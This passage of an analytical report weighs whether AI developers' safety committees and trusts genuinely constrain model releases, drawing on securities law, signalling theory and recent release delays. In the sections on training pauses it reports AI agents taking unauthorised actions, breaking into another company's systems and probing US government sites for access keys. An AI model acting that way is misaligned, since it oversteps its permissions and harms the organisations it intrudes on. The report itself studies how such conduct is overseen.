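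The filing describes a more limited role for the trust than the Journal does. Anthropic writes that the LTBT "is intended to operate as an independent body" and "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Both phrases leave room for exceptions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing also denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

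Anthropic tells investors that its Frontier Red Team checks each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that it decides case by case whether to release the model. It says these assessments "may" lead it to delay a model or restrict access, a statement that would be true even if they never had. A board safety and risk committee helps with oversight. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so it influences launches mainly through them.

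*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) points to a rule in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must explicitly approve its Risk Report. In all other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final word. The trustees would be approving only the report and not the launch, but a claim that they had approved the report would be specific enough to check.

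Shareholders who think the trust isn't working as described will find it hard to enforce its terms. Sharma reports that an outside investor or group needs at least 10% of the relevant votes, held continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL gave, such a stake might cost about $100 billion. Smaller investors can still sue if the document misled them.

Now that Anthropic is listed, its ordinary announcements carry some legal risk too. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a company can be liable for a materially misleading statement that reaches the stock market, including one in a launch post. Here the person suing must show intent or recklessness. In a 2024 case against Macquarie Infrastructure, the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't break the rule's ban on misleading statements by saying nothing, but can by telling a half-truth. OpenAI isn't listed,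 but the rule also covers its private share sales.

The law only partly protects statements of opinion. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. If a company tells investors "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" but leaves out that its own safety group concluded the opposite, investors could argue that they had a right to expect that the company's experts agreed, or at least hadn't objected.

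Lawyers put warnings in S-1 filings partly to reduce the risk of liability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline". Investors who read that can't easily claim later that they took Anthropic's safety reviews for a guarantee. The admission is also useful to anyone reading the company's system cards.

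The cover page also states that the SEC has not approved the shares or checked the document, and that "any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense". No equivalent US rule covers a developer that falsely claims its own committee approved a release.

### Consumer protection law

State consumer laws cover a wider range of claims than SB 53 because they aren't limited to catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. PPC Land (2026) reported that the complaint included ten legal claims, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and that Florida was seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The total could be large if a court counted each affected user as a separate violation.

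Consumer cases usually depend on the impression a claim leaves on a reasonable customer, so a company can lose over a sentence that is literally true. The state must also show that the claim was likely to affect customers' choices. A parent might well pick a chatbot because its maker advertises safety checks, but probably hasn't read what a system card says about the SAG.

### Would a ten-minute briefing count as a review?

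Suppose a developer's safety committee consists of four directors. At the end of a long board meeting, an executive spends ten minutes showing them one slide about a new model. Nobody asks a question or votes. The company then writes in its system card, "The committee reviewed the release."

In California, the attorney general would first have to show that the sentence concerned catastrophic risk or the company's framework, which should be easy if it appears in a section on dangerous capabilities. Proving it false would be much harder, because the directors did consider the release and a review has no minimum length. The state would have to argue that the sentence was misleading, because readers would expect a committee with the power to halt a launch to have looked at the evidence. It would also have to show that the difference between what readers would expect and what the committee did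 was material. In securities cases, that means a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important, and a court might apply the same test here.

The company would reply that the minutes list the item as a review, that its framework sets no minimum for a review, and that whoever wrote the sentence relied on the minutes in good faith. The company would probably win on these facts.

The result could be reversed if the company's framework had promised that the committee would read the full Safeguards Report before every release, because the same five words would then imply that it had done so. The company would have broken its framework and arguably made a false statement about complying with it. OpenAI's appendix contains no such promise about the SSC. A developer that makes precise promises about its reviews therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little, even if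 both publish the same sentence afterwards.

A court could also consider the passage around the sentence. If the system card described the committee as a rigorous and independent check on management, readers would take "reviewed" to mean something stronger.

If a company said only that its oversight committee had reviewed a release, and the review had taken ten minutes, that statement would hardly be enough under the EU's rules. The company would have to tell the AI Office how it made the decision, and if officials formally asked how long the committee had spent, it would have to say ten minutes. An investor suing over the statement would have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out and, if the statement was in an ordinary launch post, that the company meant to mislead or was reckless. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general set no minimum time for a review, so a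 short one wouldn't breach them unless it showed that the company's Safety and Security Committee could no longer use its powers.

The table shows how the risk changes with the wording, if the ten-minute briefing is all that happened.

| What the company writes | Is it true? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| "We have a safety committee that oversees releases" | Yes, loosely | Very low |
| "The committee received a short briefing on the release" | Yes | Very low |
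| "The committee reviewed the release" | Literally, but arguably misleading | Low |
| "The committee reviewed the full safety evidence" | No | High |
| "After a thorough review, the committee approved the release" | No | High |

The second sentence is as safe as the first and far more informative, but few companies would want to publish it. "Reviewed" sounds much better and adds only a little risk, so a careful lawyer would probably allow it but strike out "thorough".

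A commenter on the LessWrong summary of SB 53 objected that the ban on misleading statements gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That seems right for interviews and blog posts, but the objection is weaker for system cards, where large developers have to report what they did to follow their frameworks. Even there, the law requires very few details, though it penalizes false ones. If legislators required companies to state the review's date, the documents reviewed and the finding, much as US regulators do for an auditor's report, the company in the example would have to disclose its ten-minute briefing or tell a lie that the minutes could expose.

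## Whether the statements show real constraint or protect reputation

A developer takes little legal risk by writing that a committee reviewed a release, even if the review lasted ten minutes. The statement is easy to publish and makes the company look careful, so a company whose committee has no influence has as much reason to make it as one whose committee can stop a launch. Since the 1970s, economists and sociologists have studied how much an audience can learn from claims like this.

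### Costly signals and cheap talk

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who can't tell which applicants are productive. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much. If employers require between 1 and 2 units, the more productive workers gain by studying, while the others would spend more on education than they would gain in pay. Employers can then trust a diploma as a sign of productivity, even if the education taught nothing useful.

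Delaying a release can be evidence that a developer is sincere about safety, because the net loss is smaller for a sincere developer. A month's delay costs any developer about the same in lost sales, but one that thinks the delay may prevent a disaster sees a benefit beyond good publicity, while one that cares only about appearances does not. The delay is therefore evidence of sincerity only if it costs more than the publicity is worth. A review statement costs both kinds of developer almost nothing, so it does little to distinguish them.

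Economists call a free message cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that it can be informative if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer a message must be for the listener to believe it. In their main example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.05, the speaker can credibly say which of three ranges the truth falls in. If it is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing.

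AI developers and the public both want to avoid disasters, but a developer also wants people to feel somewhat safer than the evidence justifies. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that such a developer will use vague words such as "reviewed", which is near the bottom of the scale of claims. Their model doesn't fit exactly, because it assumes that lying has no consequences and nobody can check. Staff and prosecutors can check a specific claim about the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so it is more credible than the statements in the model, but "reviewed" without details is hardly more credible than they are.

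### When silence should count against a company

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper in 1981 about sellers who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check what they say. Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, and buyers assume that any seller who says nothing has goods of average quality, 5.5. The sellers with 6 or more will reveal their quality. The average among the rest is now 3, so the sellers with 4 and 5 reveal theirs too. This continues until the only seller left is the worst one, who gains nothing by speaking, so buyers can assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

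This argument would let readers assume that an AI developer which writes only that a committee "reviewed" a model has no approval to report, but only if readers know that the company has the information and the company can prove it without expense or harm to itself. Later economists showed that silence becomes ambiguous when either condition fails. Both fail for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Readers don't know whether it reached a finding on o1. OpenAI couldn't prove a favourable finding without opening its records, and a published finding might help someone suing the company.

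People also tend not to be suspicious enough when information is withheld. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found that receivers made this mistake and that senders took advantage of it by withholding bad news.

Too much scepticism can also mislead. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, citing confidentiality. Six months later, he testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay. If either request came before the interview, he was withholding facts that favoured OpenAI.

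A developer's silence about what its oversight body recommended should count more against it as the recommendation becomes easier to check. If OpenAI let its embedded assessors see the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, it could easily prove that a recommendation was favourable, and refusing to do so would look worse than it does now.

### Review bodies as ceremony

Sociologists have a different explanation for committees that change nothing, and it doesn't require anybody to lie. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because regulators, investors and the public expect them. These make an organisation look legitimate whether or not they help with its work. When they would get in the way, the organisation keeps them separate from its daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.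 The organisation also discourages close inspection and relies on people assuming that everyone else is acting in good faith.

A decoupled safety committee could have distinguished members who sincerely believe in it, meet on schedule and keep proper minutes. Proof that the committee met would therefore not show whether it influenced decisions. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or could "just be the words on paper". He thought it was too early to know which.

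A company can also follow its procedures faithfully without achieving their purpose. The SSC could read every report and delay several launches, and still miss the most serious danger because the tests behind the reports were poor. So proof that a committee constrains releases would not show that the releases are safe.

### The paper behind a dispute on OpenAI's board

*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied signalling theory to AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023, when Toner was also a director of OpenAI. The paper defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down or doesn't deliver. This is broader than Spence's idea, because the loss can come later and can be political or reputational.

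CSET described four ways to send such a signal, the same four as in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international politics. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building test facilities. It can accept instalment costs, which recur over time, such as those of regular verification. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it may later recover, for example by investing in more interpretable models.

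A review statement on its own only weakly ties a company's hands, because a promise as vague as "reviewed" is hard to break. A precise promise about what the committee will read would tie them more firmly. OpenAI's monitoring of its models is a fairly large instalment cost. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also compared OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought the system card for GPT-4 was useful but a weak signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. They praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar.

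The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman had reprimanded Toner over the paper. Altman reportedly thought it had harmed OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and Toner defended it as academic analysis. Toner later said Altman had told other directors untrue things to get her off the board. She was a party to the dispute, so her account isn't neutral.

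Toner had only criticised OpenAI in a think-tank paper, but the company's chief executive treated this as serious damage. His reaction is evidence that a reputation for caution is valuable to OpenAI. That value gives the company a motive to publish reassuring statements, but it also means the company would suffer if someone exposed a false one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts 30% confident that a developer's safety committee constrains its releases. The table shows how far different kinds of evidence should move that belief. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the committee constrains releases than if it doesn't.

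| Evidence | Chance if the committee constrains releases | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine review statement at a launch | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |
| A documented hold at the committee's demand | 20% | 2% | 10 | 81% |
| No documented hold | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 26% |
| A delay for which the company credits no committee | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 39% |

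In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, the committee constrains releases at 300 and doesn't at the other 700. A documented hold exists at 60 of the 300 (20%) and 14 of the 700 (2%). So 60 of the 74 developers with a documented hold, or 81%, have a committee that constrains releases. By comparison, 285 of the 300 and 630 of the 700 make the routine statement, so only 31% of the developers that make it have such a committee.

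Committees usually work in private, so a reader is unlikely to see a hold even at the 300 developers with effective committees. Never seeing one should therefore only slightly lower a reader's belief that a committee is effective.

Repeating the statement doesn't add much evidence either. Ten independent pieces of evidence as strong as the routine statement would raise belief from 30% to about 42%. But ten system cards from one company aren't independent, since someone may have copied the sentence from one to the next. The nine after the first add very little.

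The most important figure is the 2% chance that a company credits its committee with a delay management wanted anyway, to make the committee look powerful. If that chance were 10%, a documented hold would raise belief only to 46%. The record must therefore show that the committee asked for the delay before management had decided on one.

Kolter's testimony about the two delays is the closest real equivalent to a documented hold, though it is weaker because he chairs the committee and didn't identify the models. Even if a reader who was 30% confident that the committee really constrains releases thought this testimony only four times as likely if it does as if it doesn't, their confidence would rise to 63%. Launch posts, however many, could justify only a much smaller increase.

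### Releases that developers delayed or limited

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have several times accepted visible costs by delaying or restricting their models.

| Restriction | How long it lasted | Whom the company credited |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No delay announced | "We" |
| Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners only, April 2026 | A safer version came out in June | "Us" |
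| OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face break-in, summer 2026 | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | "We" |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | Several weeks | The company |
| OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, August 2026 | 27 days from announcement to release | "We" |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No end date announced | Its researchers, for raising concerns |

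#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first release at that level, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. One reason for using ASL-3 was a trial in which people planned how to make and acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic (2025) reported that people using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only basic internet resources. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3.

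This precaution cost Anthropic fairly little, because it had to build and run the safeguards but could still sell the model to everyone. But no public scandal seems to have forced the decision, so outside pressure explains it less well than the later ones. Anthropic wrote "we have decided" and credited no oversight body in its summary of the release. Under the policy then in force, its executives had to show the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but Anthropic did not say whether either had influenced it.

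#### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up more by withholding its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026), the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser during testing. Anthropic gave access only to a group of technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws first.

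Anthropic lost about two months of general sales of its strongest model. It released a safer version in June and described that launch as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The restriction also helped Anthropic by drawing attention to how powerful the model was and by protecting the company from blame if criminals had used it. But the danger was real enough to convince an outsider, the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

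In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model's abilities had "led us to decide" against a general release. If "us" meant the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have the final word on most releases, the decision shows that management was cautious, but not that anyone could have stopped a less cautious management.

#### The training pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped training its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Fortune (2026) noted that work on customer products continued during the pause.

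OpenAI didn't credit any committee with the pause, and it had several other reasons for one. Its models had broken into another company's systems, which would give any business reason to secure its own. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for help to slow development if necessary. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. According to Axios, OpenAI said the measures weren't simply a reaction to the break-in but were part of tightening its standards as models grew more capable.

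Anthropic had also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. It disclosed this only around the start of September, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In mid-August, perhaps while the pause was still under way, it was arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. A company interested only in its image would probably have announced the pause straight away. Anthropic may have revealed it later because OpenAI was getting credit for its own pause, but by then it had already accepted the disruption to its training.

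Nolan thought the two companies, both preparing to go public, seemed to be competing to look most attentive to safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A pause that management can start and end at will is also a poor test of a committee, because outsiders can't tell whether the committee had any say.

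OpenAI paused training again on 25 September. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents found access keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. As with the first pause, OpenAI acted after an embarrassing incident and credited no oversight body.

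#### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The slowdown of Astra fits real constraint better than reputation protection. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it also paused internal work on the model that didn't meet the company's new controls. Axios attributed the slowdown to the Preparedness Framework's rule on developing Critical models. OpenAI wrote that rule years before it knew what it would have to give up to follow it.

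It is hard to measure how much the delay hurt OpenAI because the company had never published a launch date for Astra. It released the model 27 days after the announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying customers to follow within days. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models the same week. Even a short delay can hurt a company when a competitor launches, but OpenAI may have lost little if Astra would have needed most of those weeks anyway.

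OpenAI credited neither the SAG nor the SSC with the delay, so it is also unclear who applied the rule. A company can be bound by its own written rules even if no committee can enforce them, and the Astra case is better evidence that the rules constrained OpenAI than that a committee did.

OpenAI gave a different account of its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI researchers had voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came three days after the second training pause and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, events that may have made the decision easier. Still, the researchers' concerns are a more specific explanation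 than the company had given for Astra, and they suggest that staff can influence a launch without a formal vote.

All these restrictions belong in the last row of the worked example, as delays that the company did not credit to a committee. They are good evidence that both companies will sometimes give something up for safety, at least under pressure. They are much weaker evidence on whether an oversight body could have made them do it.

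### Influence without a veto

Defenders of review bodies can answer that a committee can change a launch without refusing it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions, in which people adjust their plans to what someone with power over them is likely to accept. Staff who know that the SAG will read their Safeguards Report have a reason to fix weak safeguards before submitting the report. Executives who expect the SSC to oppose a wide launch may propose a limited one. An effective committee might therefore approve nearly everything it reviews.

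Kolter testified that the SSC's requests for information caused delays more often than its two formal requests for delay did. No launch post mentioned any of these requests. Counting only vetoes would therefore miss most of the committee's influence.

If an effective committee usually gets its way early, the chance of a documented hold in the worked example might be 5% instead of 20%. Finding no documented hold would then be almost no evidence against the committee, lowering belief that it is effective only from 30% to 29%.

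A record of no blocked releases is almost no evidence that an oversight body constrains a developer, because a committee that everyone ignores would have the same record. The body may still have influence if staff fix problems before review because they expect the reviewers to use their power. This is more plausible for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, than for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose advice leadership can reject. An executive has less reason to redesign a launch to satisfy advisers who can't stop it, though the SAG's written objections could be awkward later in court.

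Public statements may also restrain a company later. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules on GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published them. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October asked it to honour its promise on embedded assessors, and critics judged the November pilot against that promise. If a company sets up a committee for show, employees, journalists and prosecutors may later expect the committee to work.

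The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may expect it to work. Even the ceremonial structures Meyer and Rowan describe need members, and some of those members take the job seriously. Paul Christiano joined the committee while publicly criticising the AI industry's safety record, including OpenAI's. If OpenAI had wanted the committee only for show, it could have chosen less critical members.

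### Why reputation may explain more

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI's documents on Astra mention the SAG when explaining why the model was safe enough to launch, but not when explaining why OpenAI had waited. If the SSC had asked for the delay, saying so would have been the most convincing evidence OpenAI could offer that its oversight works. OpenAI could have said this in one sentence without revealing how anyone voted or helping attackers.

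Grossman and Milgrom's argument is stronger here than for the missing verdict on o1, because OpenAI certainly knows who decided to slow Astra down and could easily have named a committee. The obvious reason not to credit the SSC with the delay is that management made the decision, though OpenAI may just have been following its habit of writing "we". Management could have acted without any prompting from the SSC, and in that case the delay would be no evidence that the committee matters.

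The timing of the restrictions also supports the sceptics' view. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed public embarrassments, and so did Anthropic's. An independent committee would sometimes stop things without public pressure. But outsiders wouldn't normally hear about those cases, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic also restricted Claude Opus 4 and Mythos without a public scandal, which doesn't fit the pattern.

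The rules may be the best place to look for decoupling, because a company can relax them and keep the committee. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which had never stopped a launch as far as outsiders know. OpenAI was rewriting its framework while it was deciding what safeguards Astra needed. Both companies gave reasons unrelated to reputation, and a rewritten rule can be stricter than the old one. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, which it hadn't done before the break-in.

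On this evidence, the sceptics are right about the routine statements, which would look almost the same whether or not the committee had any power. But they go too far if they conclude that the committees do nothing, because Kolter's testimony is hard to explain if the SSC is purely ceremonial, unless the requests concerned delays management had already accepted.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

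The useful evidence comes from cases where reviewers and management disagreed. If management also wanted to wait, a delay does not show that the committee had any effect.

| What to look for | What to expect if reviewers constrain releases | What to expect if they mainly protect reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Launch plans from before and after a review | Dates, safeguards or access change after a written request | Plans stay the same, or changed before the reviewers saw them |
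| Leadership's responses to objections | Leadership usually accepts them, and explains when it doesn't | Few objections on record, or leadership overrules them without written reasons |
| Delays with no public incident | Some, including when competitors are launching | Almost none |
| Changes to the rules | Stricter or unchanged after a hard case | Looser just before or after a rule becomes expensive |
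| Evidence given to reviewers | Includes recent failures and near misses | Mostly summaries that support the launch |

A developer could supply much of this without naming a model or a reviewer. For example, the SSC could publish each year how many releases it considered, how often it asked for more information and how often a launch date moved as a result. Kolter has already given a partial count in court, so confidentiality evidently doesn't rule out publishing totals. A company could still inflate the numbers by counting trivial requests, but an assessor with access to the committee's papers could check a sample.

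The planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework offers a test that needs no inside access. OpenAI has described the safeguards it used for Astra in some detail, so outsiders will be able to compare them with those the new framework requires for the next Critical model and see whether OpenAI explains any it drops.
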